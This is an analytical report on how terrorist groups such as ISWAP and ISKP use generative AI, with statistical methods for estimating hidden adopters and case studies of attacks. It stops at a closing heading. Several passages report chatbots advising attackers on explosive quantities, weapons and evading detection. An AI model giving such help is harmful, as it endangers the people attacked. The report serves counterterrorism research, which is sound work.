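Researchers who monitor propaganda can follow many groups at once from a safe distance, and their archives go back to the first days of public chatbots. In December 2022, less than a week after ChatGPT's release, a regular user of an Islamic State chat server wrote that he had asked ChatGPT how to establish the caliphate. He found the answer "smarter than most activists", according to CREST, a British centre for research on security threats.

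In 2023 Tech Against Terrorism collected early examples of terrorists using AI and judged that this use was still experimental. The Middle East Institute reports that the collection included posters by a media outlet aligned with al-Qaeda and an Islamic State message that a supporter had transcribed and translated with AI. It also included posters made or touched up with AI that appeared on official channels of Hamas's armed wing after the 7 October 2023 attack. Posters on an official channel are good evidence that someone in the group's media operation used AI, or at least accepted work from someone who did.

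Most of the material is harder to attribute. In spring 2024, AI-generated newsreaders began to present reports of Islamic State attacks. *Mapping Terrorist AI Use* (Wells, 2025) attributes bulletins about attacks in March and May of that year to Islamic State Khorasan Province (ISKP), the movement's Afghan branch. CREST attributes such newsreaders to an Islamic State media division called News Harvest. *AI-Powered Jihadist News Broadcasts* (Borgonovo, 2024) reports that a user posted one such video on Islamic State's own chat server after the March attack on a Moscow concert hall. Borgonovo considered even this an advance, because all earlier AI material had circulated among supporters outside the movement's private channels. The newsreaders could therefore be evidence of AI use by ISKP, by Islamic State's central media or by an individual with access to the chat server.

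The broadest survey comes from MEMRI (2025), a Washington institute that monitors jihadist media, and covers 2022 to 2025. According to Swindle's *AI Apps Like ChatGPT Have Created 'New Era of Terrorism,' Study Reveals*, the 117-page report names Islamic State, al-Qaeda, Hezbollah, the Houthis and Hamas. It describes them experimenting with AI to make posters, music videos, audio versions of texts and films that glorify their leaders, and to plan attacks. HSToday's *The Urgent Need for a Task Force*, which previewed the study, adds the Taliban and "a host of smaller groups". The Taliban have governed Afghanistan since 2021, so they no longer belong in a count of non-state groups.

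MEMRI's list is useful for deciding which groups to look into, but it would overcount the groups with organised use because it includes activity by a group's admirers alongside the group's own experiments. In the preface, the retired American general Paul Funk writes that supporters of Islamic State and al-Qaeda are discussing how they might use AI in the future. Those discussions are a reason to keep watching the supporters, but they aren't yet use by either organisation.

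Guides that a group publishes are better evidence. ISKP's English-language magazine, *Voice of Khorasan*, has encouraged its readers to use AI tools, as Glazzard, McIlhatton and Martin (2026) note in *Will Generative AI Fundamentally Change Terrorist Threats*. Somebody at the magazine must have spent time on the subject, and the advice is meant for others to follow. There is less reason to think it has worked, since Glazzard and colleagues find that terrorists' use of AI for propaganda and recruitment has so far been small in scale and had little effect.

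ISWAP is the best test of how much this kind of monitoring misses, because two very different accounts of the group cover the same months. In June 2025 GNET (2025), a research network on extremism and technology, described African terrorist groups' use of AI as emerging and unsophisticated. It cited an article from that April, according to which ISWAP used AI for "video editing and the editing of written electronic communications". If Juelich's interviewees are right, ISWAP had by then been receiving AI training for about two years and had a unit that advised on explosives. GNET's description may well have been accurate about editing, but it left out the uses that leave no trace online.

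### Slow adoption, or adoption out of sight

In September 2025, Wells used mostly public evidence to argue that terrorists had been slow to take up AI. ISKP's AI newsreaders had attracted much attention but hadn't become routine, and most propagandists still used older tools. Even on the British far right, where AI imagery was more common, only about 2% of the X posts that researchers examined from early 2025 contained it. Wells knew of three recent incidents in which someone had used AI to prepare for violence. AI didn't seem to provide anything in these cases that would have been difficult to get by other means, and at least two may not have been terrorism.

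The strongest part of Wells's argument is a comparison with organised crime. Criminals quickly adopted AI for fraud, fake identities and abusive imagery, and a market developed for models without safeguards. This makes several explanations for terrorists' slowness less convincing. Difficulty or expense should have held criminals back too, and most of the tools are free and easy to use. Old and hierarchical crime groups also adopted them. Wells suggests, among other possibilities, that terrorist groups in the worst-affected regions are doing well enough without AI. Thomas Hegghammer, a Norwegian scholar of jihadism, similarly wrote in an unpublished 2026 paper that Glazzard and colleagues cite that jihadis didn't appear to be using generative AI, because they had no operational need for it.

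Juelich concluded the opposite, that adoption "has been significantly underestimated in both scope and character". She and Wells differ mostly because they had different evidence. Her main finding is about what happens inside the camps, which Wells had almost no way of observing. They hardly disagree about propaganda, since she also thinks that terrorist groups have been slower than expected to use AI for it and that supporters and unofficial outlets did so first.

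A group may also have good reasons to use AI in private while avoiding it in public. Glazzard and colleagues discuss the risk that supporters will see AI-made propaganda as inauthentic, which is especially serious for jihadists because they value canonical religious authority highly. Some online supporters have argued that AI is un-Islamic. These concerns need not stop a commander from asking a chatbot how to repair a captured gun, since his followers will never hear about it. A shortage of AI propaganda is therefore weak evidence about whether a group uses AI in its operations.

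Boko Haram's hierarchy seems to have helped it use AI, although Wells thought that hierarchical groups might fail to see what AI could do for them. Its leaders chose trusted people, had them trained and decided who could have access. Hegghammer's explanation fits the group even less well, because its members described many operational needs.

It is much less certain whether Boko Haram is typical. It has a reputation for adapting quickly, and ISWAP could draw on Islamic State's trainers and subscriptions. Tricia Bacon, a terrorism scholar at American University who had recently been in Mogadishu, thinks that al-Shabaab, al-Qaeda's affiliate in Somalia, is some way behind. American air strikes have made it wary of phones and the internet, and it is already busy spreading drone skills it learned from the Houthis. Its propaganda also worked well in four languages before chatbots existed, so it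 has less use for AI translation than ISKP, which is trying to expand. Bacon admits that she doesn't know everything al-Shabaab is doing, and the precautions it takes to hide its phones from American drones also make its phone use hard for researchers to see.

Wells may turn out to be largely right about the effect of AI. Bacon thinks AI makes some groups 5% or 10% better at some activities, and perhaps 20% at most, but these are an expert's rough figures and aren't based on measurements. Juelich agrees that the gains so far are mostly in efficiency, although she thinks they can add up until a group solves a problem it couldn't solve before. It is quite possible that groups took up AI faster than Wells thought and that it has made less difference to them than the word "adoption" suggests.

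Wells also predicted that AI will appear in more terrorism cases as more people use chatbots routinely, even if groups make no special effort to exploit it. If future counts show more use by individuals, the increase could therefore reflect the general growth in chatbot use. A rise in organised use would be harder to explain this way.

### The groups observed so far

The table gives the highest step of access that the evidence supports for each named group. The last column is a judgement about whether the group itself reached that step, not about how dangerous the use was.

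| Group | Highest step shown | Evidence and period | Source | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ISWAP | Organised use, with effective access for some tasks | Former members describe trainers, laptops, subscriptions and an AI unit, 2023 to mid-2025 | HSToday, Byman and colleagues | Fairly high for organised use, medium for effective access |
| JAS | Organised use, with effective access for some tasks | Former members describe training and an AI unit, up to mid-2025 | HSToday | Medium |
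| Islamic State's central network | Organised use | Its operatives reportedly trained and equipped ISWAP, 2023 to 2025 | ASIS, Chow | Medium |
| ISKP | Organised use, for propaganda | News bulletins in 2024, translation, and advice in its magazine by 2026 | Wells, Glazzard and colleagues | Medium |
| Hamas | Individual use, for propaganda | Posters on official channels, from October 2023 | Middle East Institute | Medium |
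| Houthis | Individual use; organised use and effective access if the Yemen cell was theirs | Propaganda monitoring, 2022 to 2025; weapons software, disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026 | Swindle, Anthropic | Low, because of attribution |
| Al-Qaeda | Individual use | Isolated examples, most activity by supporters, up to 2025 | Wells, Swindle | Low to medium |
| Hezbollah | Individual use | Named among groups that have experimented with AI, 2022 to 2025 | Swindle | Low |
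| Al-Shabaab | Nominal access | No confirmed use, though researchers see only part of its activity, 2026 | Byman and colleagues | Low |

At least four groups have been observed making organised use of AI: ISWAP, JAS, ISKP and Islamic State's central network. The minimum rises to eight if individual use counts. At least two groups, the Boko Haram factions ISWAP and JAS, have been observed with effective access, or three if the Houthis are included. None of this evidence shows a named group running an open-weight model without safeguards or using a restricted frontier model. The users in Anthropic's report had only its Haiku, Sonnet and Opus models, not the stronger Fable and Mythos, except in one case where someone was illicitly copying a model's abilities.

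Three of the four groups with organised use of AI (ISWAP, ISKP and the central network) belong to the Islamic State movement, so counting movements instead of groups gives two. The evidence for three of the four also comes from the same set of interviews. The Cambridge study argues that similar training has probably reached other Islamic State affiliates, since the movement spreads technical skills across its branches. That is plausible, but nobody has observed it, so a minimum count excludes those affiliates.

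The minimum count is also out of date. ISWAP's training began around 2023, but the public didn't learn about it until July 2026. A group that set up a similar unit in 2025 could easily be missing from the table. If Juelich had spent the past decade studying a different insurgency, ISWAP would probably still be known only for editing videos, and JAS might not be in the table.

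## Estimating the groups nobody has observed

Researchers have found four terrorist groups that make organised use of AI, and they have probably missed others. The simplest way to allow for the missing ones is to divide the number found by the share that researchers could have expected to find:

$$N = \frac{n}{p}$$

The estimated total number of groups using AI is $N = n/p$, where $n$ is the number observed and $p$ is the detection probability (the chance that a group using AI shows up in the evidence). Four observed groups imply a total of eight if half of such groups show up in the evidence, and 40 if only one in ten does.

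Nobody has measured $p$, but it must differ a lot between kinds of use, since researchers who monitor propaganda noticed the AI newsreaders but missed ISWAP's AI unit. A single value would be too low for media work and too high for operations. Making a separate estimate for each kind of use and adding them up would be better, but each estimate would depend on very few groups.

Even when $p$ is known, the estimate is unreliable if the numbers are small. Suppose 20 groups use AI and each has a 20% chance of discovery. Observers would find four on average, but they could easily find only one or as many as seven, and the formula would then give five or 35 instead of 20. This example assumes that discoveries are independent, but the real ones weren't, because the evidence for three of the four groups comes from the same interviews. Mistakes also matter more as $p$ falls. At 10%, every group that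 researchers wrongly count as a user adds ten to the estimated total.

### Hidden plots and busy agents

The detection probability also depends on how hard people look. In 2007 MI5, Britain's domestic security service, reported that it was monitoring about 2,000 people it believed to be supporting al-Qaeda. An agency can only watch as many people as it has staff for, so the figure partly reflected the size of MI5. In *Terror Queues* (2010), Edward Kaplan, a management scientist at Yale, asked how many suspects MI5 would have found with twice as many agents, and built a model that estimates the number of undetected plots from how busy the agents are.

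In this model, plots are like customers in a queue and undercover agents are like the staff who serve them. A free agent looks for new plots, and an agent who has found one stays with it until the arrests. If there are $X$ undetected plots and $f$ agents, of whom $Y$ are busy, the number of plots detected per year is

$$\delta \times X \times (f - Y)$$

where $\delta$ is the yearly rate at which one free agent finds any given plot. In Kaplan's invented example, terrorists start 100 plots a year, and a plot that nobody disturbs takes a year on average to reach an attack. There are 30 agents, and each needs about three months to get from detecting a plot to stopping it. With $\delta$ at 0.1, the numbers settle at 40 undetected plots and 15 busy agents. The agents detect 60 plots a year (0.1 × 40 × 15) and the other 40 end in attacks. The agency can't see the 40 hidden plots, but it can count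 its busy agents, and in this example two more busy agents than usual suggest about one more hidden plot.

Kaplan also allowed for false leads, which terrorists have good reason to plant because chasing them keeps agents away from real plots. He illustrated the model with suicide bombing in Israel, where successful attacks averaged 19 a year and interceptions 66 a year from 2000 to 2007. If a bombing takes three months to prepare, 19 successes a year imply about 4.75 undetected plots in progress at any moment (19 × 0.25). The three months are an assumption, and so is the number of Israeli undercover teams, which is secret. The model is also better suited to periods when the level of terrorism is fairly constant.

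*Estimating the Duration of Jihadi Terror Plots in the United States* (2012), also by Kaplan, calculates the number of plots in progress without secret data, by multiplying the number that start each year by how long they last. From court records and press reports, Kaplan identified 35 jihadist plots against Americans between September 2001 and June 2011, and could roughly date the beginning of 30 of them. Those 30 lasted 270 days, or 0.74 years, on average. About 3.06 of them began each year, so about 2.26 were in progress at a time. Adjusting for the five undated plots raises this to 2.64. The estimate excludes plots that fizzled out on their own.

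These methods work because a plot that agents fail to detect usually ends in an attack, which everybody notices. AI use doesn't lead to a similarly visible event, so a group can run an AI unit for years without producing anything outsiders would recognise as an AI unit's work.

Analysts could still borrow the idea of multiplying a rate by a duration to estimate the number of hidden groups. The public learned about ISWAP's training roughly three years after it began. If four groups a year set up AI units and each stayed hidden for three years, there would be 12 hidden groups at any time. But the figure of four a year is invented, and one group is a poor basis for an average delay. The calculation also misses groups whose AI use never becomes public, much as Kaplan's misses abandoned plots, and it assumes that groups adopt AI at a steady rate, which is unlikely for a technology this new.

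### Comparing two lists

Capture-recapture estimates the detection probability from the overlap between two lists, so nobody has to guess it. The method comes from the study of wildlife. A biologist catches some fish, marks them, releases them and later catches a second batch. If a third of the second batch have marks, the first catch was probably about a third of all the fish. *Frequently Asked Questions* by HRDAG, a group of statisticians who work on human rights, traces the method to an 1896 report on fish migration and its use on human populations to 1949. The US Census Bureau now uses it to check its population count, and epidemiologists use it to estimate how complete their disease registers are.

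For terrorist groups, two lists would take the place of the two catches. As an invented example, suppose AI developers have together identified 12 groups using their models, while field researchers and courts have identified 20 groups using AI, and six groups are on both lists. The developers have found six of the 20 groups on the other list, or 30%. If they found 30% of all groups using AI, their 12 groups imply a total of 40:

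$$N = \frac{n_1 \times n_2}{m} = \frac{12 \times 20}{6} = 40$$

Here $n_1$ and $n_2$ are the lengths of the lists and $m$ is the overlap. With small numbers this formula tends to give too high an answer, so statisticians often use Chapman's correction:

$$N = \frac{(n_1+1)(n_2+1)}{m+1} - 1 = \frac{13 \times 21}{7} - 1 = 38$$

The two lists contain 26 different groups (12 + 20 − 6), so about 12 to 14 groups would be on neither. The uncertainty is large, with the usual 95% interval around the estimated total of 38 running from about 23 to 53. Totals below 26 are impossible because the lists already contain that many groups.

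The calculation depends on the lists being independent, and these two probably wouldn't be. If developers read the field researchers' reports, search their own records for the groups named there and find three more, their list grows to 15 and the overlap to nine. The estimate then falls to 33 (15 × 20 / 9), although the number of groups using AI hasn't changed. Lists also overlap too much when some groups are easier to find than others. Healthcare Economist, a blog, gives the example of a bird survey that tends to catch the same old, fat birds both times, which makes the estimate too low. Large, careless terrorist groups would have the same effect, because both developers and courts are more likely to come across them.

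False attributions can push the estimate either way. If four of the 20 groups on the field list don't use AI, and are there only because of posters their admirers made, the correct estimate is 12 × 16 / 6 = 32, and the errors have added eight groups. The estimate is just as sensitive to matching errors. If an unnamed case like Anthropic's Yemen cell were on the developers' list and analysts failed to match it to a group on the field list, the overlap would be five instead of six and the estimate would rise to 48. A wrong match would raise the overlap to seven and lower the estimate to about 34.

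Groups that only run open-weight models offline can never appear on a developers' list. If field researchers were as likely to find these groups as any others, the estimate would still be about right, because the offline groups they found would lengthen the field list without adding to the overlap, and so raise the total. But a group that takes the trouble to work offline is probably also careful about phones, visitors and defectors, which makes it harder for field researchers to find. If 15 such groups were missing from both lists, the estimate would stay at 40 when the true number was 55, and researchers couldn't detect the gap from the data.

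Extra lists would help with some of these problems. HRDAG's *Multiple Systems Estimation* explains that analysts with three or more lists can drop some of the assumptions that two lists require, because they can estimate how the lists depend on one another. Propaganda monitoring could supply a third list for terrorist groups. However, analysts would then have to divide a few dozen groups among seven combinations of lists, some of which would probably be empty. The estimate would also still omit any group that no list could ever catch.

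Rossmo and Routledge (1990), in *Estimating the Size of Criminal Populations*, used the method to estimate the size of two hidden populations, migrating fugitives and street prostitutes in Vancouver. They chose homogeneous groups and treated each as a closed population, meaning that nobody joins or leaves during the count. Terrorist groups vary widely, and they split, merge and take up AI while researchers are still compiling the lists.

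Even a single list can be enough if it records how often each offender appears. *Capture recapture to estimate criminal populations* uses Dutch police records in this way, including records of domestic violence offenders. If police encounter offenders at random, the number never caught can be estimated from the numbers caught once and twice. A developer could in principle do the same with bans. If it had banned eight groups once and four groups twice, a simple version of the calculation would give an estimate of about eight groups never banned (8² / (2 × 4)). But the developer would have to know which accounts belonged to which group, and a banned group may well switch to another company, which would make a second ban much less likely than the first.

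*Estimating the size of a hidden finite set* (2018), a review of such statistical methods, mentions extremists, combatants and terrorist plots among the things analysts may want to count. The Vancouver and Dutch studies counted people, and there are far more offenders in a city than terrorist organisations in the world. An estimate of the number of organisations would therefore be much less stable, even with equally good lists.

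### How drones spread

Another approach is to model how a technology spreads. Adoption often follows an S-shaped curve, slow at first, then fast, then slow again as few potential users remain. A common formula for this is

$$N(t) = \frac{K}{1 + e^{-r(t - t_0)}}$$

where $K$ is the number of groups that will eventually adopt, $r$ is the speed, and $t_0$ is the date by which half of them have done so.

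Drones are the obvious precedent. The Institute for Economics & Peace's *Global Peace Index 2026* (2026) reports that 565 armed groups carried out at least one drone attack between 2018 and 2025, but that count includes more than terrorist groups. The accompanying chart covers both state and non-state forces, and *Terror groups are using Frontier AI to improve their tactical planning*, on the institute's Vision of Humanity website, confirms that the 565 include militaries and criminal networks. The index also reports that drone strikes rose from 364 in 2018 to over 42,000 in 2025, but 57% of the 2025 strikes took place in Ukraine.

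*What's driving conflict today*, by ACLED, an organisation that records political violence, counts non-state groups alone and reports that 469 of them used drones in attacks at least once in the five years to 2025. This is closer to what is needed, but it still includes gangs, cartels and local militias. It is also about seven times the figure of at least 65 violent non-state actors able to deploy drones by 2023. Part of the difference must come from growth and part from definitions. The number is smaller still under a narrower definition. The Institute for Security Studies' *Drones a propaganda tool for Africa's armed groups* mentions an estimate of nine non-state groups in Africa with military-grade drones.

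ACLED describes the growth since 2020 as exponential, but only 58 of the 469 groups first used drones in 2025. If most of the other 411 also started since 2020, the average before 2025 was nearer 100 a year, so the spread may already have been slowing. Drone use can still spread very fast within a single country. ACLED recorded one drone attack in Colombia in 2023, 38 in 2024 and 149 in 2025, according to The Guardian (2026), and by then almost all the major armed groups there were thought to be using drones.

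There are far too few dated cases of groups adopting AI to fit a curve. Suppose that two groups have adopted it by some date and $r$ is 0.9 a year. A year later, about four groups will have adopted it if 20 eventually do, and about five if 200 eventually do. No existing evidence could distinguish four from five, but after five years the first curve gives 18 groups and the second gives 95.

It is more useful to ask how the technology moves from one group to another. Juelich thinks knowledge of AI is spreading along the routes that already carried weapons skills and drone knowledge, HSToday reports. The spread of drones shows that such routes exist. When Islamic State's Sahel branch attacked the airport in Niamey, the capital of Niger, in January 2026, an Islamic State video showed fighters speaking Kanuri, a language more common around Lake Chad. ACLED took this as a possible sign that experienced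 drone operators from ISWAP, Islamic State's West Africa branch, had helped, although it was not certain that the attackers used drones. Groups with different ideologies can also work together. In Somalia, al-Shabaab and its rival Islamic State Somalia are both working with the Houthis to develop drones, according to ADF Magazine. In Myanmar, where resistance groups first used drones in December 2021, some organisations specialise in passing the knowledge on to drone forces, according to ACLED.

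The simplest network model gives each tie to an experienced group a probability $q$ of passing the skill on. A group with $m$ such ties has then adopted it with probability

$$1 - (1 - q)^m$$

and adding up these probabilities gives the expected number of adopters. Islamic State and its branches make up about ten groups, three of which are already among the four observed. If each of the other seven has one tie to the central network, and $q$ is between a quarter and three-quarters, about two to five of them have had similar training. The average hides an important possibility, though. Islamic State's leaders may have decided to train every branch or only a favoured few, in which case the true number is more likely to be near seven or near zero than in the middle.

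The spread of drones is an imperfect guide to the spread of AI. A group has to buy drones, smuggle them in and practise flying them, while a commander with a phone can start using a chatbot without any help from abroad. A network model could therefore miss groups that taught themselves. On the other hand, every rival could see how useful drones were on the battlefield, while AI advice is much harder to observe and copy.

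### Asking experts

When data are this scarce, risk analysts often turn to structured expert judgement. In *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025) include the number of actors attempting a given kind of attack as a factor in their risk models. They have mostly applied the method to cybercrime. They ask experts for a most likely value and a range for each quantity, using a procedure called IDEA. The experts first answer alone, then compare and discuss their answers, and finally revise them in private. A computer then draws many random values from the resulting distributions and combines them into a range for the overall risk.

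The same procedure would work for counting groups. A panel could derive the total from separate estimates of the detection probability for each kind of evidence, the chance that training has reached each Islamic State branch, and the share of unconnected groups that have set up AI units. Experts who disagreed about the total could then see which of these estimates they disagreed about.

Scoring experts' estimates makes it harder for them to claim more certainty than they have. Suppose an expert gives a range that she is 90% sure contains the answer. A standard score is the width of the range plus 20 times the distance by which the answer falls outside it, and lower is better. If the answer turns out to be 34, a range of 10 to 60 scores 50, while a range of 20 to 30 scores 90 (10 + 20 × 4) because it misses the answer. An expert who always gives enormous ranges also scores badly, because the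 width counts toward the score.

The true total never becomes known, so the organisers can't score experts' estimates of it. They can score experts on related questions with known answers, such as how many groups first used drones in a given year, and on predictions, such as how many groups researchers will have publicly linked to organised AI use by the end of 2027. These scores are only a partial check, because someone who does well on drones may still be poor at judging hidden AI use.

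The more serious problem is that the experts have all read the same few studies. A panel in early 2026 would probably have given a low number, since the public evidence then suggested that terrorists were adopting AI slowly. The same panel might have given a much higher number in August, after Juelich's study came out. Close agreement among ten experts may therefore provide little more evidence than a single set of interviews.

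### What the evidence supports today

Nobody seems to have published a count of terrorist groups with access to AI, at any level of access. Juelich's study leaves open how far the practice has spread and which groups have received training. The closest figure comes from ICCT's *“Tell me how to make a bomb”* (2026), which identifies at least eleven terrorist and extremist plots in Europe and North America since the beginning of 2025 that involved generative AI. This figure can't be converted into a number of groups, because it is a count of plots and one of ICCT's examples is a teenager arrested in Montreal.

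For organised use, the minimum is the four groups already observed. The ceiling is every group on whichever list the analyst has chosen, here the US list of early 2025, without the cartels. It has about 70 entries, including all four groups. For nominal access, the true number is probably close to that ceiling. For organised use, an estimate between the minimum and the ceiling requires assumptions like these:

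| Groups on the US list | Assumed share with organised use | Low | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Observed (4) | All | 4 | 4 |
| Other Islamic State branches (about 7) | 25% to 75% | 2 | 5 |
| All others (about 59) | 5% to 30% | 3 | 18 |
| Total (about 70) | | 9 | 27 |

If the total is between 9 and 27, researchers have found between 15% and 44% of the groups with organised use. Most of the interview evidence ends in mid-2025, so the range describes that period better than the end of 2026. There is too little evidence to estimate effective access in the same way.

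Most of the width of the estimated range comes from the 59 groups with no known link to the training, and the shares assumed for them are guesses. The low figure of 5% fits Bacon's view that even al-Shabaab, a large and capable group, is some way behind. The high figure of 30% would still be too low if AI units have spread among terrorist groups as quickly as drones spread among those in Colombia.

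## How AI use affects bombings, raids and other conventional attacks

Terrorists carry out bombings, shootings and raids often enough for researchers to compare one year with the next. EU countries had 120 terrorist incidents in 2023, according to Euro Security's *New report*, and 58 in 2024, according to EconoTimes' *EU Reports Find Younger Terror Suspects, Unprecedented AI Propaganda Use*. Chatbots became much more common over those two years, but the drop in incidents is not evidence that AI reduces terrorism, because other causes can easily halve or double the number of attacks in a year and could hide any effect of AI.

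### Four possible effects

AI could lead to more attempts, help attackers complete more of their plots, increase the number of deaths per attack, or make attackers harder to catch. In the expected-harm formula, more attempts mean a higher $a$ and deadlier attacks mean a higher $h$. The chance of being caught is part of the success probability, which can be split in two:

$$p = (1 - d) \times s$$

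Here $d$ is the chance that the authorities stop a plot, and $s$ is the chance that it works if they don't.

For simple attacks, $p$ is already high. Of the 120 incidents in 2023, the authorities foiled 13, nine failed and 98 were completed, so $d$ was about 11%, $s$ about 92% and $p$ about 82%. If AI had enabled all 120 plots to succeed, the number of completed attacks would have risen by 22%. The maximum possible increase is probably larger, since police also made 426 arrests for terrorism offences that year and must have stopped some plots too early for them to count as incidents. Still, AI could increase the number of attempts, or the deaths per attack, by more than it could increase the success rate of simple attacks. This doesn't apply to large bombings, which amateurs often fail to carry out.

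Kempkey and colleagues expect AI-assisted planning to raise both the attempt rate and the success rate of catastrophic terrorism. They are less sure about deaths per attack, and see only a "realistic possibility" that AI-assisted planning will make attacks more severe.

Using AI could raise or lower an attacker's chance of being caught. A company-run chatbot keeps a record of what its users ask. In June 2025, OpenAI's automated system flagged a ChatGPT user who was describing scenarios of gun violence, and staff debated whether to tell the police, according to a Mother Jones article in the AI Incident Database. OpenAI banned the account but didn't alert the Canadian police because it saw no credible threat. Eight months later, the same user became the suspect in a school shooting in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, that killed eight people. In another case, such a record might have led to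 an arrest. An open-weight model run at home leaves no such record, and many models will also advise on avoiding detection. However, CSIS expects AI to help the authorities spot suspicious purchases and travel.

### What the tracker counts

The most quoted count of AI-assisted attacks comes from Tech Against Terrorism. By 1 July 2026, its tracker listed more than 30 public cases, which involved at least 11 AI tools and were linked to more than 70 deaths. The organization doesn't seem to have published a newer total.

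A case qualifies if AI acted as an "operational assistant" in terrorism, violent extremism or mass violence. The press release doesn't explain how much help that requires, or whether an allegation in a lawsuit is enough. "Mass violence" also seems to include school shootings with no political aim, which most definitions of terrorism exclude. The 70 deaths occurred in attacks where someone used AI, and may include deaths that would have happened without it.

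ICCT's count of eleven plots is smaller because it covers a narrower region and period and includes only the preparation of attacks. The same analysis also gives the number as twelve, perhaps only because one plot falls outside the region or period.

Tech Against Terrorism does not break its cases down into groups and lone actors. Most of the well-known cases involve one person. GNET reports that an attacker in Pirkkala, Finland, who targeted female students, used ChatGPT to help with planning. The attackers in Tumbler Ridge and Las Vegas also acted alone. The clearest case of a bombing by a group is the one in Delhi in November 2025. Trackers are also poorly suited to recording insurgencies. If Boko Haram's AI units advised on 50 raids, a tracker could count that as one case or 50, and nobody outside the group could list the raids. VOX-Pol's *Responding to AI Misuse by Violent Extremist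 and Nihilistic Actors* (2026) separates attackers into four categories and compares how they misuse a range of AI tools.

### Three attacks with and without AI

In DW's *Could AI help al-Qaeda and other groups plan terror attacks?*, Yuri Neves of Moonshot, a company that counters online extremism, raises the main question of whether AI provides information that a person couldn't otherwise get. Answering it for an individual attack means guessing what the attacker would have done without AI, using a search engine and whatever else he had.

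On New Year's Day 2025, Matthew Livelsberger blew up a Tesla Cybertruck outside the Trump hotel in Las Vegas. According to Breaking Defense's *Overlooking the obvious*, law enforcement described it as the first known incident in which someone used ChatGPT to build an explosive device. Livelsberger had asked ChatGPT about quantities of explosives. SFist's *ChatGPT Has Now Been Used In Two High-Profile, Violent Attacks* notes that he was an Army master sergeant. A career soldier knows more about weapons than most people and knows whom to ask, so he would very probably have managed something similar without a chatbot, though he might have needed a little more time to read.

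Livelsberger was the only person who died. Earlier the same day, a man in New Orleans killed 14 people by driving into a crowd. Terrorism researchers Broekaert and Clarke, who warn against assuming that technology determines outcomes, note that his tools included smart glasses and a rented truck. The two men may have had different goals, so their attacks aren't a fair comparison of chatbots and trucks, but they do suggest that getting technical help with a bomb is not the surest way to kill more people.

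AI help is more likely to have mattered in the Delhi case. *AI models provide assistance to terror attacks* (McElroy, 2026) reports Tech Against Terrorism's finding that a cell aligned with al-Qaeda used ChatGPT to research bomb-making before the explosion at the Red Fort. A charge sheet filed by India's National Investigation Agency in May 2026, cited by CSIS, reportedly accuses the main suspect of using YouTube and ChatGPT to learn how to make a "rocket" device and in what proportions to mix the ingredients.

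ChatGPT may have helped the cell avoid some failed experiments, because novices can easily get proportions wrong and a chatbot, unlike a video, answers follow-up questions. However, the suspect was also using YouTube and might have found the same answer there. The quoted question is about a rocket, while the bomb that exploded in Delhi was in a car. A charge sheet is also the prosecution's version of events, and prosecutors need to show what the suspect did, not what he would have done without AI.

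The third case is ISWAP's motorcycle jumps over trenches, which its fighters copied from a film with AI's help. Eighteen fighters died in training and eight made the jump, according to The Decoder's *Terrorist groups are using every major AI chatbot for attack planning*. The idea came from the film, and the group had the motorcycles and riders and was willing to lose them. AI may have made the jump possible, but it may also have led commanders to try something that killed 18 of their men, and an estimate of uplift would have to subtract those losses. An experienced motocross rider would probably have taught them better, but ISWAP may not have had one.

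### Why use doesn't show cause

It is not clear that the attack depended on AI in any of these three cases, but a summary can easily make it sound that way. OECD's *AI Chatbots Used by Terrorist Groups to Plan Attacks and Manufacture Weapons* (2026), an incident record with an AI-generated summary, describes chatbots as "directly facilitating terrorist activities and resulting in deaths and material damage". The evidence shows that terrorists got usable answers and that people died in attacks, but not that the answers contributed to the deaths.

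Growth in the number of cases doesn't by itself show that AI is affecting attacks. *AI Use in Terrorist Plots and Attacks Surges in 2025* (Broekaert and Webber, 2025) reports a sharp rise, but chatbot use was also rising among people who weren't planning attacks. Suppose terrorists plan 100 attacks a year and AI makes no difference to any of them. If 10% of the planners use chatbots in one year and 40% do two years later, only because chatbots have become more popular in general, a tracker that recorded every case would go from 10 cases to 40. The deaths linked to AI would also rise about fourfold.

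Comparing plotters who used AI with plotters who didn't is no better, because the two groups differ in other ways. Someone with no training and no accomplices has more reason to ask a chatbot and is also more likely to fail. AI users could therefore fail more often than other attackers even if AI helped all of them. Chat logs also make AI use easier to prove after an arrest than after a suicide attack that destroys the phone, so failed plots would be overrepresented among known cases of AI use.

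The lawsuit over the shooting at Florida State University shows how hard it is to determine whether AI use affected an attack, even when the conversations are available. Victims' families allege that ChatGPT gave the attacker detailed advice on the choice of weapon, timing, and how to get more casualties and media attention, according to OECD's *OpenAI Sued After ChatGPT Allegedly Aided Florida Mass Shooter* (2026). The AI Incident Database records that the accused has pleaded not guilty and that OpenAI denies responsibility. If the allegations are true, the advice might have changed how many people were hit but not whether the shooting happened. A court can decide whether OpenAI was negligent without estimating that effect.

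### A study that could find an effect

A better approach is to follow groups over time. Researchers would measure how a group's attacks changed after it was trained in AI, and subtract the change over the same period in a similar group that had no training:

$$\text{effect} = (T_{\text{after}} - T_{\text{before}}) - (C_{\text{after}} - C_{\text{before}})$$

$T$ is the result for the trained group and $C$ the result for the comparison group. Suppose the trained group overran 20% of the bases it attacked before the training and 35% afterwards, while the comparison group improved from 20% to 30% without AI. The estimated effect of AI is five percentage points, which is the trained group's 15-point gain minus the comparison group's 10-point gain.

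This comparison works only if both groups would have improved at the same pace without AI, which is a strong assumption for insurgencies. ISWAP was acquiring drones at about the time of its AI training, and the foreign instructors may have taught it other things too. Its commanders also gained battlefield experience every year, and the armies they fought changed as well. If the comparison group had none of these advantages, the calculation would attribute their effects to AI.

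Al-Shabaab in Somalia is a better comparison than most because it learned about drones from the Houthis but seems to be behind in AI. However, it operates in another country, fights other enemies and faces American air strikes. Researchers could also compare commanders within ISWAP, who use the same drones against the same enemy, if they knew when each was trained. But leaders probably trained their best people first, which would skew the comparison.

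Even with a perfect comparison group, the small number of raids would make the estimate imprecise. With 50 raids by each group before the training and 50 after it, the 95% margin of error on the five-point estimate would be about 24 points either way. Reducing the margin to five points would require well over 1,000 raids per group in each period, so a modest effect on the success of raids could remain undetectable for years. Each of the four effects would also need its own measure, and two of the measures are poor because outsiders rarely hear about attempts that a group abandons or plots that an army disrupts without announcing it.

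Account bans might offer a clearer test. If a company closed all of a group's accounts and the group's bombs then became less reliable until it found another model, drones and experience would be a poor explanation, since the group would still have both. The company would have to tell researchers who track the group's bombs when it closed the accounts. Nobody seems to have published either kind of study, so former Boko Haram members' reports of stronger explosives are still testimony about AI's effect, not a measurement of it.

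### Cheaper attacks or deadlier ones

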